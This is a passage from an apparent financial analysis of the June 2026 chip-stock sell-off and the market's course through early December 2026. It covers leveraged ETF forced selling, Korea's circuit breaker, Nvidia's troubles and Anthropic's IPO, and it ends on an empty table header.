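*Record Trading Day Reflects Growth of Leveraged ETFs in the Market* (Miller, 2026) gives the loss for SOXL. The 10.4% is the fall in SOXX, an ordinary fund that tracks a similar index. *Direxion's 3x Tech ETF TECL Collapsed 19.93% Friday* (Williams, 2026) gives the figures for TECL. For USD, the fall in the index is half the fund's own loss. Smith wrote that USD lost slightly more than twice as much as SOXX, but twice SOXX's fall would have been almost 21%, more than USD lost. USD's index probably gives more weight to Nvidia, which fell only 6.2%.

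The funds delivered what they had promised for the day, but over two days SOXL lost more than three times as much as its index. SOXL rose 16% in the next session, so $10,000 invested on Thursday had fallen to about $6,900 on Friday and recovered to about $8,000 on Monday, a loss of 20%. Judging by SOXL's own gain, its index fell 5.7% over the same two days, and three times that is 17%. The fund lost the extra 3 percentage points because it had sold exposure at Friday's low close and had less left to benefit from the rebound.

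This difference can become very large over long periods. On November 20, SOXL was 90% below its June 22 record close, while SOXX was down 43% (Phillips, 2026, *SOXL Crashes 32% in Its Third-Worst Day Ever*).

### How large the forced sales were

For every $10 billion that SOXL held on Thursday evening, the 10.4% fall required it to sell about $6.3 billion of chip exposure. The fund's size in early June is uncertain. Investors had withdrawn a record $2.3 billion in one week of late May, according to *Direxion 3X Semiconductor Bull ETF Flips From $2.3B Outflow to $1.09B Inflow* (2026). In mid-November the fund held about $17 billion, based on Phillips's report that South Korean investors' $5.78 billion was about a third of it. A fund of that size would have had to sell $10.7 billion on June 5. But by mid-November SOXL's price had fallen more than 80% from its June record and investors had put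 in new money, so this figure indicates the order of magnitude at best.

Micron allows a better comparison with trading in the underlying share. MUU, the twofold Micron fund, had nearly $8 billion in late June, according to Funds Society. If it was that large on June 4, Friday's fall required it to sell

2 × $8 billion × 13.3% = $2.1 billion.

That is about 3% of the $70 billion of Micron shares that investors traded that day. The sale would matter more in the final minutes. If a tenth of the day's trading happened around the close, the sale would equal about 30% of that closing trading, before counting the Micron shares that SOXL and other leveraged funds also had to sell.

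The Japanese bank Nomura estimated that when leveraged funds were at their largest in June, they together had to trade about $10 billion for each 1% move in the underlying securities, according to Zhang's (张) *杠杆资金正在绑架AI行情？*, a Chinese account of a Bloomberg analysis. If those securities fell by 4.8% on average, as the Nasdaq-100 did, the funds had to sell a little under $50 billion on June 5. The average fall could have been larger, because AI-related companies made up 58% of the exposure of funds that bet on rising prices, compared with 26% in 2022. But the funds may not yet have reached their peak size, and some of the sales took place in Asia.

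Earlier estimates are somewhat lower. Kawa reported in *$22 billion in selling from leveraged ETFs the next shoe to drop* that, during the tariff selloff of 2025, JPMorgan's Bram Kaplan calculated that leveraged funds had to sell about $5 billion for each 1% fall in the market. Technology accounted for about three-quarters of the exposure they had to sell. McGee reported for Reuters that the bank later estimated the funds sold $26 billion at the close on October 10, 2025, and that these sales contributed significantly to the day's losses. The S&P 500 fell by a similar amount on June 5, but chip shares fell further, so forced sales of well over $26 billion are plausible.

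Investors also traded shares of the funds heavily among themselves. Leodex's *SOXL semiconductor ETF surpasses Apple, Amazon trading volume* reports that 104 to 108 million SOXL shares changed hands on June 5, more than Apple's and Amazon's combined. On June 9, investors traded a record $90 billion of US-listed leveraged and inverse funds, about half of the funds' total assets and more than three times the daily volume a year earlier, according to Miller. For comparison, trading in all US exchange-traded funds totaled $306.8 billion the next day, according to ETF Action's *Gold Liquidation & Leveraged Shorts Dominate EOD ETF Flows* (2026).

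The $90 billion doesn't measure forced selling, because the fund doesn't have to trade when one investor sells SOXL shares to another. How much it must trade depends on its assets, the index's move and any money that enters or leaves the fund.

### Do leveraged funds move closing prices?

Economists disagree about how much leveraged funds' trades move prices, though most studies of the US market have found small effects. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (Zhao, 2026) reviews this literature. Ivanov and Lenkey, Brøgger, and others found small effects that were smaller still when the trades were easier to predict. By mid-afternoon, anyone can calculate roughly what the funds will have to sell, so other traders have time to arrange to buy it. Tuzun, Todorov and several others, however, found that the funds made price moves larger late in the day.

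Zhao, an economist at Princeton, argued that both groups could be right, because the effect depends on how large the funds are compared with the market in which they trade. He measured this with a "loop gain", written ℓ. It is the funds' required trade for a given price move, multiplied by the effect of such a trade on the closing price. If something lowers the price by 1%, the funds' sales lower it by another ℓ%. That second fall requires more sales, which lower it by ℓ²%, and so on. The total is

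1 + ℓ + ℓ² + ℓ³ + … = 1/(1 − ℓ),

and the funds are responsible for a fraction ℓ of the whole move.

The loop gain was between 0.03 and 0.10 for every US company Zhao studied except MicroStrategy, a software company that owns a large amount of bitcoin, where it was 0.22. If the 0.03 to 0.10 range applied to chip shares generally on June 5, leveraged funds caused between 0.3 and 1 percentage point of the chip index's 10.3% loss. Micron's loop gain could have been higher, since its leveraged funds had grown very quickly.

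South Korea is an example of what happens when the funds are much larger. The memory maker SK Hynix fell 9.9% in Seoul on June 5, and funds that tracked it had to sell shares equal to 36% of an average day's trading. That session ended about six hours before the US jobs report, so neither the report nor the forced selling in New York can explain the fall. SK Hynix's average loop gain was 0.51 in the weeks after Korea introduced new leveraged funds. In September the Bank of Korea concluded that the surge in leveraged investing had widened swings in Korean share prices, according to Han (한, 2026), in *한은 "레버리지 ETF 투자 급증, 주가 변동성 확대"*.

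Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, warned G20 finance ministers in August that leveraged funds could amplify a correction. The Federal Reserve gave a similar warning on November 13, Phillips reported.

Glow (2026), in *Friday Facts*, doubted that demand for leveraged funds had surged, because they held only about 1% of the money in exchange-traded funds worldwide. He accepted that they could still do damage if investors sold them in large amounts during a sharp fall. Their small share is not very reassuring, because a fund's effect on the closing price depends on how much it trades in a few shares in a few minutes, and the ordinary index funds that hold most of the other 99% don't have to sell when prices fall.

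### Forced selling or a change of opinion

If forced selling caused much of June 5's fall, it should have left some trace in the timing of the fall, in the following days' prices and in trading volume.

The timing gives it some support. About 35% of the chip index's fall between Friday's open and close came after 2:40 p.m., in the last fifth of the trading day. SpotGamma estimated that dealers' hedging was also adding to the fall by then.

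Selling by leveraged funds explains the final hour less well. The Nasdaq composite recovered slightly after 3:18 p.m., when the funds had to do most of their selling. Traders who expected those sales may have sold beforehand and bought from the funds at the close. In Zhao's model, such traders sell as soon as they hear the news, which would have been early on Friday morning. A late slide is therefore a less reliable sign of selling by leveraged funds than it might seem.

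Prices after the weekend are harder to interpret. Forced selling does not change what a company will earn, so a price it pushes down should recover soon after it stops. Zhao found that in Korea about 75% of the first day's response to US market news reversed by the next day's close, but found no significant reversal in Nvidia or AMD.

The chip index regained about half of Friday's loss on Monday, June 8, which Roytburg described as investors treating the fall as a buying opportunity. Part of the rebound was mechanical, because leveraged funds had to buy as prices rose. By midday on Wednesday, June 10, however, the index was less than 1% above Friday's close (Sosnick, 2026, *I Shouldn't Leave*). If temporary pressure had caused most of Friday's fall, more of the recovery should have lasted, although renewed fighting in the Persian Gulf had given investors new reasons to sell by Wednesday.

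Trading volume was only somewhat above average on June 5, which gives little sign of a rush to sell. Prices can still fall a long way on moderate volume if buyers withdraw. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street dumped nearly $1 trillion in tech stocks by midday*, reports that Michael Monaghan of Founder ETFs explained another sharp drop in technology shares, on June 9, this way. But share volume is a crude test of forced selling because it counts a $900 share the same as one that costs a few dollars. Micron made up only about 0.3% of the shares traded that Friday, so even very heavy forced selling in a handful of expensive chip stocks would barely have changed the total.

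## What markets did from June 8 to December 2026

Korean investors first reacted to New York's June 5 fall on Monday, June 8, because Seoul's stock exchange had already closed for the weekend when it happened. The Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell 8.29% that day, about twice the Nasdaq composite's loss on Friday. Chip shares in New York still reached a new record two weeks later. They fell sharply in late June and July, recovered part of the loss, and fell much further in October and November.

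### The trading halt in Seoul

The Kospi opened 1.38% lower. By 9:03 a.m. it was down 8.40%, and an automatic circuit breaker stopped all trading, according to Jun (2026) in *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*.

A circuit breaker halts a whole market after a steep fall, which gives investors time to check the news. Korea's has three stages, which apply when an index stays at least 8%, 15% or 20% below the previous close for one minute. The first two each stop trading for 20 minutes, and the third closes the market for the rest of the day. The Kospi had ended Friday at 8,160.59, so the first stage applied below about 7,508.

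The trading halt was the third of 2026, after two in March during the first days of the Iran war, and the ninth since Korea introduced the rule. The Kospi closed at 7,484.41, ten points above its level when trading stopped, so the day's whole loss came in the first few minutes. The halt may have calmed investors, or the sell orders that had built up over the weekend may have run out.

Samsung Electronics fell about 10% and SK Hynix about 8%. Roytburg noted that these two memory makers account for roughly half of the Kospi, so they took about 4.5 percentage points off the index. The other half must have fallen by more than 7% on average to produce the rest of the loss. In New York on Friday, the S&P 500's companies outside technology had lost less than 1%.

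Jun gives several reasons why the selling in Seoul was so much broader. Foreign investors were selling Korean shares heavily, and the won opened at its lowest level against the dollar in 17 years. Korean analysts also blamed Broadcom's results, the risk of higher US interest rates and uncertainty about SpaceX's coming share sale. The Kospi had risen more than 60% since early April, so many investors had large gains to protect.

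Single-stock leveraged funds, which Korean regulators had approved in May, probably made the swings larger. Each fund follows one company instead of an index, so all its end-of-day trades are in that company's shares. More than a dozen of the funds tracked Samsung or SK Hynix, and investors traded 212 trillion won of them (about $140 billion) in the first month, according to UBS's *Understanding semis volatility*. The funds' forced trades would have added to both Monday's loss and Tuesday's rebound, when the Kospi rose 8.18% to about 8,097, less than 1% below Friday's close.

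### New York on June 8 and 9

The selling had eased by the time New York opened on Monday. The chip index rose 5.6% to about 12,905, roughly half the 11.4% gain it needed to return to Thursday's close after Friday's 10.3% fall. Broader indexes moved much less. The Nasdaq composite gained 0.9% to 25,929.66 and the S&P 500 gained 0.3% to 7,405.73, while the Dow slipped 0.2%.

Choe reported that Friday's biggest losers led the rebound. Micron rose 9.9% but was still almost 5% below its Thursday price. Marvell rose 9.6% in its first session after S&P Dow Jones Indices said the company would join the S&P 500. Funds that track the index have to buy a new member's shares, so Marvell's gain had a cause separate from the rebound.

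On Tuesday, June 9, the Nasdaq composite was down more than 4% by midday, over 3% below its close on Friday, June 5. It then recovered most of the loss and finished about 1% lower, roughly level with Friday's close. "Nobody knows exactly why," Roytburg wrote. Marvell lost 10%, giving back its gain from the day before, and other chipmakers were the largest group of losers.

Investors moved some of the money into companies that have little to do with AI. Smucker, which makes peanut butter, rose by more than 10%, and the paint maker Sherwin-Williams and the retailer Home Depot were also among the biggest gainers.

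Roytburg mentioned two possible reasons for selling chip stocks on Tuesday, June 9. SpaceX was due to sell its shares that Friday, and the government was about to publish two inflation reports, which could have changed expectations about the Fed. But Treasury yields barely moved on Tuesday, so a new fear of higher rates is an unlikely cause. The 4% fall mostly disappeared within hours, with no clear news in either direction, which looks like a temporary shortage of buyers. June 9 is therefore a better example of short-lived selling pressure than June 5, when prices kept falling until late in the afternoon.

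### SpaceX's debut and the rout of June 23

SpaceX's offering mattered to the AI trade because much of the company's $1.75 trillion valuation rested on renting out computing power. It had rental contracts worth about $75 billion, Roytburg reported. The largest named contract was with Google, which would pay $920 million a month, or $30 billion in total, to use about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Morningstar valued the company at less than half of what SpaceX was asking.

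Chip shares rose strongly around the time of the sale. On Monday, June 22, the chip index closed at a record 14,634.72, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). It had gained almost 20% since June 5, more than recovering that day's loss, and had more than doubled since the start of the year.

The chip rally is weak evidence that investors sold chip stocks in early June to pay for SpaceX shares. If they had, chip stocks should have recovered once the SpaceX sale was over, and they did. But the chip index rose to about 5% above its previous record close, so buyers must have had other reasons to pay more for chip shares than they did before anyone needed cash for SpaceX.

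The next day there was another rout, which again began in Seoul. The Kospi fell almost 10%, and Samsung and SK Hynix each lost more than 12%, according to Nguyen in *Micron and Sandisk lead a sharp tech selloff in a 'gut-check' moment*. In New York, Micron and the storage-memory maker Sandisk both fell about 13%. Marvell lost more than 9%, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and Teradyne, which make chip-manufacturing equipment, each lost more than 8%.

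Traders offered Nguyen a long list of possible causes:

- An outside report had raised fears about the price of memory chips.
- SpaceX's shares, by then on the market, were falling as investors closed their positions.
- Chip stocks had doubled in less than six months.
- Korean investors had borrowed heavily to buy shares.
- Cheap Chinese AI models, and customers' efforts to use fewer tokens, could reduce demand for computing power.

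(Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process and that AI companies charge for. A customer who needs fewer of them also needs less computing.)

Jeffrey Favuzza, of the trading desk at the investment bank Jefferies, said his team didn't believe in any single explanation. Some of the explanations concern long-term demand for chips and others only how investors had paid for their shares, so they lead to very different forecasts. Both kinds could account for the memory makers' large losses, since memory prices were in doubt and Korean investors had concentrated their borrowed money in Samsung and SK Hynix.

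Investors were nervous before Micron's results, which were due on the evening of June 24, and the results did not restore the rally. The chip index has not closed above its June 22 record.

### Margin calls in July

The chip index lost 20.6% in July, Ehsan reported. It had never closed above 14,634.72, so it ended the month no higher than about 11,620. Investors who had bought at the June 5 close were then losing money, after being almost 20% ahead on June 22.

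Korea had the sharpest losses. In one week in mid-July, the Kospi fell 9% in a single day and another 6.4% on Thursday, when Samsung fell 8.8% and SK Hynix fell 11.5%. By then the index was more than 25% below its June high.

Borrowing turned some of these losses into forced sales. An investor who borrows from a broker to buy shares must keep the value of the account above a minimum. If it falls below that, the broker makes a margin call, a demand for more money, and sells the shares if the investor can't pay. According to UBS, the 9% fall led to margin calls on more than 1.2 million individual accounts, and brokers forcibly closed more than 300,000 of them.

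Given these numbers, the evidence of forced selling is much stronger for Korea in July than for New York on June 5, where it consists mostly of estimates. Korean investors had to sell because of the size of their loans, whatever they thought of the memory business.

Chipmakers' profits were growing very quickly. Samsung expected its second-quarter profit to be 19 times as high as a year earlier. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips for companies such as Nvidia, reported a record profit, up 77%. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits on chips, raised its revenue forecast for the year to 10% above what analysts expected. The July fall came despite these results. UBS also cited doubts about how long AI spending would last and continuing tension in the Middle East, and it expected the big technology companies' planned investment to exceed the cash from their operations soon.

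The Bank of Korea told parliament that overseas hedge funds had also built up large leveraged positions in Korean chipmakers and then closed them during the July fall, according to Hedgeweek's *Bank of Korea flags chipmaker-linked derivatives*. It gave the example of Situational Awareness, an American hedge fund that invests in AI and had reportedly used leverage of up to four times. At that level, a 10% fall in the shares a fund holds costs it 40% of its own money, which leaves it little choice about when to sell.

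### Korea's response to leveraged funds

President Lee Jae Myung ordered regulators to act quickly to protect investors. The head of the Financial Services Commission, Korea's financial regulator, said it would soon announce measures to limit the risks of single-stock leveraged funds. This promise contributed to the 6.4% fall that Thursday, according to UBS, since limits on the funds could reduce buying of Samsung and SK Hynix.

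New rules for Korean funds could solve only part of the problem, because investors could buy similar products abroad. The combined value of Hong Kong's leveraged funds on the two companies had grown more than twentyfold in the first half of the year. BlackRock's U.S. fund of Korean shares, which held about a quarter of its money in SK Hynix, took in $2.8 billion in one week in July.

Leveraged funds in Hong Kong still affect prices in Seoul, because the banks that provide their swaps hedge with Korean shares, futures and options. The Bank of Korea therefore asked for closer scrutiny of overseas derivatives as well as the domestic funds.

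### The records of September and October

By the end of September the chip index had recovered to 12,628.62, slightly above its June 5 close but still 14% below its June record. The broader indexes did better, and the Nasdaq composite gained 599 points on September 21 to reach a new high (Venema, 2026, *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*). Intel, AMD and the processor designer Arm surged that day on optimism about Muse, a new AI agent from Meta.

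On October 6 the Nasdaq composite closed at 27,599.79, its second record in two days, and the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.95. The Nasdaq was up 7.4% from June 5 and the S&P 500 was up 5.9%. The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) credited steadier oil prices, which had lowered Treasury yields a little and reduced the odds of another rate rise that month. AMD said it would greatly increase its supply of chips in 2027 to meet demand. Marvell, which had raised its revenue forecast for 2028, gained 5.8%.

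Treasury yields had fallen, but from a very high level. The ten-year yield's lowest point on October 6 was 5.28%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), compared with 4.54% on the day of the June rout. In the valuation example with an 8% discount rate and 5% growth, a rise of 74 basis points would lower a share's price by about a fifth. Share prices were higher anyway, partly because expected profits had grown. Analysts forecast that S&P 500 companies would earn 30.6% more in the third quarter than a year before, and technology companies 66.5% more. The rise in share prices despite much higher yields is a further reason to doubt that an increase of 5 to 7 basis points could have caused much of the fall on June 5.

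Few stocks contributed to the October record. On the Nasdaq exchange, barely more stocks rose than fell, and 182 hit their lowest price in a year, three times as many as hit their highest. The Dow was still about 5% below its August record. But Nvidia reached an all-time high on October 6, with a market value close to $6 trillion. The broader indexes depended even more on the largest technology companies than they had in early June.

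### From October 6 to the elections

The decline began the following week. By October 16, the Nasdaq composite had fallen 5.3% in ten days, to about 26,140. Both it and the S&P 500 had just had their worst week since late June. Investors feared that higher interest rates would limit spending on data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026). The Nasdaq composite regained 1.1% on October 19, but chip shares continued to fall later in the month. In the late morning of October 30, Intel was down 28% and the chip index was down more than 7%, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026).

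The chip index fell 15.4% in October and ended the month at 10,688.80. That was 12.5% below its June 5 close, before most of the events that journalists later used to explain the November fall.

On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the chip index fell more than the 10.26% it had lost on June 5. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) put the loss at 12.25%, while *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it at 11.48%. AMD lost 13.5% that day and was up 13% the next morning.

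The elections became a common explanation for the month's losses. Democrats won a sweeping victory, and voters strongly supported moratoriums on new data centers on several ballots. A moratorium would delay chip orders even if demand for AI kept growing. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, said data centers would now be more expensive and slower to build.

### The crisis at Nvidia

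Nvidia was one of the steadier chip stocks on June 5 but one of the weakest in November, for reasons that had little to do with its sales.

On November 8 Jensen Huang told Nvidia's staff that he had had an affair. The New York Times had reported that US officials had identified the woman, a business executive, as a Chinese spy. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation but said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets, according to *Nvidia investigates Chinese Spy Claims after CEO Jensen Huang admits affair* (Gooding, 2026). A spokesperson said Huang would continue as chief executive "without interruption", but he left the post less than two weeks later.

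Investors worried about who would run the company and about its sales abroad. Members of both parties in Congress were asking how advanced Nvidia chips had reached China, and Nvidia and AMD could lose some of their customers if export controls became stricter. AMD faced questions about its own ties to blacklisted Chinese companies.

Nvidia reported good quarterly results, with very high demand for its chips, and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. Its shares kept falling anyway. November 19 was their sixth straight day of losses, and on November 20 they fell another 14%. By then the company had lost more than $2.5 trillion in value since October 6, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Late that Friday, Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting.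 The news probably came too late to have started the day's fall.

Investors reacted to Nvidia's results in November much as they had to Broadcom's in June. Both companies were growing quickly, but investors sold the shares because they doubted that the growth would last. Broadcom's shares fell after a disappointing forecast, whereas Nvidia's fell even though the company improved its forecast, so the doubts must have been considerably stronger in November.

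### Anthropic's offering and the fall of November 20

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of Broadcom's main customers, priced the largest initial public offering in history at $83 a share on November 18. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion before the stock lost much of its gain, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic's debut fails* (2026).

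| Anthropic's shares | Price |
|---|---|
| Offer price, November 18 | $83.00 |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 |
| Highest price, November 19 | $115.10 |
| Close, November 20 | $88.91 |

Anyone who bought at Thursday's high had lost 23% by Friday's close, while investors who received shares in the offering were still up 7%. Bomey put the loss on Friday alone at 8.5%, and Schwab put it at 9.1%.

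Investors had hoped that a successful debut by Anthropic would revive the AI trade, but its shares slid, which gave them another reason to sell. Some investors may also have added to the pressure by selling other AI shares to buy Anthropic's, similar to the SpaceX explanation for June's fall. Ellerbroek said the money for Anthropic was "coming from somewhere", so he was reluctant to read much into the first day's trading.

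On Friday, November 20, the Nasdaq composite fell 5.28% to 22,617.73, leaving it 18% below its October 6 record and 12% below its June 5 close. The S&P 500 fell 3.70% to 6,910.39, nearly 12% below its record, and the chip index fell 10.73%. The week was Wall Street's worst since the tariff rout of April 2025.

Schwab described a combination of causes: doubts about who would pay for AI data centers, Anthropic's falling share price, the election results, Nvidia's troubles, signs that AI spending was slowing, and expectations of higher interest rates. The list gives no way to tell how much each one mattered. The behavior of other assets does narrow it down a little, and it differs from June 5 in three ways:

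| | June 5 | November 20 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 sectors that rose | 5 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Treasury yields | rose | fell sharply |
| VIX at the close | 21.51 | above 37 |

On November 20, investors bought government bonds for safety, and even large banks' shares fell 3% or more. This fits a wider fear that a slowdown in AI spending would hurt the economy. There was little sign of that fear on June 5, when utilities, health care companies and property companies all gained. A sudden jump in interest rates can't have been the main cause of the November 20 fall, because it would have lowered bond prices. But expectations of rate rises had been increasing for weeks and may have made investors less willing to hold expensive shares.

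### An erratic recovery in late November

The next week was the US market's strongest in more than a year, according to *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026). Chip stocks fell sharply again on November 24, when the chip index lost 7.88%. But by the close on Friday, November 27, the Nasdaq composite was up 6.7% for the week, at 24,129.50, and the S&P 500 was up 5.6%. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) described investors as divided between looking for bargains and worrying about the cost of AI.

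On November 30, Anthropic rose almost 16% and Alphabet rose 7.35% after Jefferies praised its latest AI model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Micron and SK Hynix each gained more than 6%.

The chip index still finished November 11.7% lower, at 9,438.71. It was the first time since 2008 that the index had lost more than 10% in two consecutive months. Nvidia fell 25.5% in the month and Marvell 26.2%, while Broadcom fell 0.6%. Nvidia's shares ended the month at $152.55, about a quarter below their price on the evening of June 5.

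### The first week of December

Chip stocks continued to recover on December 1. AMD gained 8.4% after Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, chose its processors, and the AI chipmaker Cerebras gained 17% on a partnership with Nvidia, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The Nasdaq composite closed at 24,800.05. On December 3, the chip index closed at 10,002.29, its first close above 10,000 since November 13.

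It fell 6.4% the next day, to 9,362.48. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's target. OpenAI spends heavily on computing, and much of that money goes to chipmakers, so a revenue shortfall raises doubts about future orders. CoreWeave, which rents out access to AI chips, was down 12% shortly before the close, and SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, swung from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one Tokyo session, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

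Nvidia fell 7.8%. The day before, senators had pressed Huang, recently reinstated as chief executive, about chips that ended up in China. Nvidia also said it would miss the December 4 deadline for its quarterly report to the SEC and expected to file by December 9.

The Nasdaq composite lost 2.37% on December 4 and the S&P 500 lost 1.47%. As on June 5, that morning's jobs report was a surprise, but this one was weak. Employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add around 85,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The ten-year Treasury yield fell to 5.02%, and traders reduced their bets on rate rises in 2027, though they still saw a 95% chance of a rise at the Fed's meeting on December 8 and 9. Chip shares had one of their larger falls of the year even though interest rates moved in their favor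 that day. Outside technology the market held up well, with more S&P 500 stocks rising than falling an hour before the close.

Broadcom, whose forecast had started the June selling, was due to report its next results on December 9.

### Index levels since June 5

The percentages in the table are changes from the June 5 close. The chip index did not return to its June record in October, so the table's October entry for it is the September 30 close, just before the broader indexes peaked.

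The chip index's level on November 20 is an estimate. On that day SOXX, the ordinary chip-stock fund, was 43% below its June 22 close. The same fall would put the index at about 8,300. But SOXX lost slightly more than the index over October and November as a whole, so the index may have been as high as 8,600.

| 2026 | Nasdaq composite | S&P 500 | Chip index |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | 25,709.43 | 7,383.74 | 12,220.76 |
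| October 6 | 27,599.79 (+7.4%) | 7,818.95 (+5.9%) | 12,628.62 on September 30 (+3.3%) |
| November 20 | 22,617.73 (−12.0%) | 6,910.39 (−6.4%) | about 8,300 to 8,600 (−32% to −30%) |
| December 4 | 24,186.78 (−5.9%) | 7,297.07 (−1.2%) | 9,362.48 (−23.4%) |

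## How analysts read the fall, and how their readings held up

On June 9, with chip shares falling again, Choe (2026) asked in *Mystery NASDAQ selloff adds tension into a make-or-break week* whether AI stocks were heading for a long downturn or "just needed a shake-out". Since Friday, different analysts had attributed the fall to new doubts about the AI boom, the need for a pause after a very fast rally, crowded positions, or the jobs report and the Fed.

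The chip index was 20% above its June 5 close by June 22 and 23% below it by December 4, so almost all of these readings looked right at some point. Few of the analysts had said how long theirs would take to come true.

### A crack in the AI trade

Brian Jacobsen of the investment adviser Annex Wealth Management compared the technology rally to Icarus flying too close to the sun. He saw Alphabet's share sale as the first warning and SpaceX as one of the "shiny new toys" pulling money out of older winners, Roytburg reported. He argued that AI companies needed more money than their businesses produced, and that the shares they sold to raise it would compete with chip stocks for investors' cash. Jacobsen also doubted the new toys. The description of his weekly program, The Investment Show's *Space X* (2026), called SpaceX "a massive, still-unproven AI bet".

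Dennis Dick, a trader at Triple D Trading, told Reuters on June 5 that many people had been "blindly buying the dip", meaning they bought after every fall because prices had always recovered. He said this had made them money, "but that ended today".

Mark Hackett of the insurer Nationwide thought investors were asking whether growth had peaked, according to GMT Eight's *U.S. AI Trading Frenzy Collapses as Jobs Data Fuels Fed Hike Fears* (2026). On this view, the shares could fall even if AI profits kept rising, because the profits would rise more slowly.

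Few of the people who spoke of a "crack" in June were analysts. Tech Jack Solutions' *Nasdaq Falls 4.18%, Chip Stocks Hammered* (2026) said that three pressures had "cracked the AI trade", while Khazanchi (2026) posed it as a question in the headline *Is the AI Boom Cracking or Just Catching Its Breath?* In early July, The Next Web (2026) used the word for another fall in chip shares, which got worse after reports that SK Hynix was slowing its expansion of memory production. Schwab put "AI Trade Cracks" in a headline on November 20. Writers thus used the word for three different sell-offs over five and a half months, so it described a bad day for AI shares rather than a forecast.

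### A healthy pause

Mike Wilson, chief US equity strategist at Morgan Stanley, called the fall "a healthy reset". In a note that Choe quoted on June 8, he wrote that a correction had been "inevitable and ultimately healthy" if the bull market was to last until the end of the year. He kept his S&P 500 target of 8,000, 8.3% above Friday's close.

Chris Larkin, a managing director at Morgan Stanley's E*Trade, agreed that the market had been due for a reset after nine straight weekly gains. He wrote that the week's losses had not derailed the rally but might have made it "more sensitive to negative surprises in the near term".

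Jensen Huang told investors that the fall was a chance to buy because demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. In March he had projected $1 trillion of combined sales through 2027 for two generations of Nvidia's chips, double an earlier forecast, Roytburg reported. Huang knew more about Nvidia's orders than any analyst, but he also ran the company, so he could not easily have advised investors to sell.

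Alexander Wah, founder of the investment firm Prince Capital, said the firm had sold part of its holdings before June because AI shares had risen so much. He told Business Insider that he saw people "taking gains" more than a vulnerability in chip stocks, according to techflie's (2026) repost of the article, *Why high-flying chip stocks are suddenly looking vulnerable*.

### Positioning, not fundamentals

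Ohsung Kwon, chief equity strategist at Wells Fargo, said that Friday's reaction was "more driven by positioning rather than fundamentals", according to Culp and Singh. Positioning is how much of a stock investors already own, and fundamentals are the company's sales and profits. Kwon called the chip sector "way overbought" but did not think its bull market was over.

Kwon's forecast for the wider market was much less optimistic. Wells Fargo's year-end target for the S&P 500 was still 7,300, according to Miami Herald's *Wells Fargo raises S&P 500 target, predicting strong earnings* (2026). Even after the fall, the index was about 1% above that target. Ten days later, the bank raised the target to 7,950.

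Michael Ball of Bloomberg also saw a repricing of crowded AI investments rather than a collapse, GMT Eight reported. Giuseppe Sette, president of the investment platform Reflexivity, agreed that the investments were crowded but was more worried about it. He told Business Insider that the selloff "wasn't random", because concentrated ownership, high valuations and very high expectations had left "little room for error". Kwon expected the problem to disappear once investors had sold some shares, but Sette thought it had built up throughout the rally and that one bad day would not necessarily fix it.

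### A rate scare

Jose Torres, an economist at Interactive Brokers, published *Wall Street Turns Defensive as Blockbuster Payrolls Send Yields to the Nosebleeds* (2026) while the market was still falling. He pointed out that employers had added more than 170,000 jobs for three months in a row. The Fed could no longer cite a weakening labor market as a reason to cut rates or leave them alone. His colleague Sosnick wrote in *Good Numbers, Bad Results* (2026) that bargain hunters had rescued the market on Thursday but did not do so again after the jobs report.

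Ryan Detrick of the investment firm Carson Group attributed the fall to both interest rates and positioning. He said the report had put the Fed in "a tough spot" and the market was "throwing a fit by hitting the big winners so far this year".

Two analysts accepted that investors were afraid of higher rates but thought the fear was mistaken. Fundstrat (2026), an investment research firm, argued on June 8 that traders were wrong to bet on a rate rise, because pay was growing more slowly than prices and workers lacked the bargaining power to demand more. Christopher Hodge made a similar argument. Neil Dutta of the research firm Renaissance Macro said that rate rises need not hurt shares if strong job growth caused them.

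### Where the readings conflict

Most of these explanations can be true together because they explain different parts of the fall. The jobs report may explain why the worst losses came on Friday rather than Thursday. Crowding may explain why Micron and Marvell fell much further than the average share. Neither shows whether investors were right to think less of AI companies than they had a week earlier.

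But Jacobsen and Kwon disagreed outright about share sales. Jacobsen saw Alphabet's as a warning. In a June 15 note, Kwon's team called the hyperscalers' race to raise capital "a big tailwind" for chipmakers, since much of the money would be spent on chips (Singh, 2026, *Wells Fargo raises year-end S&P 500 target on stronger earnings outlook*). Both could be right at different times, because new capital pays for this year's orders, but next year's depend on investors being willing to put in more money.

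Two disputes are easier to settle. Dick and Huang gave opposite advice on whether to buy, and Torres and Fundstrat made opposite forecasts for the Fed.

### One week, four months and six months later

The table shows what each reading implied for prices and how well it held up. Jacobsen and Dick gave no price targets, so some of the implications are inferences.

| Reading | What it implied | About one week | Four months | Six months |
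|---|---|---|---|---|
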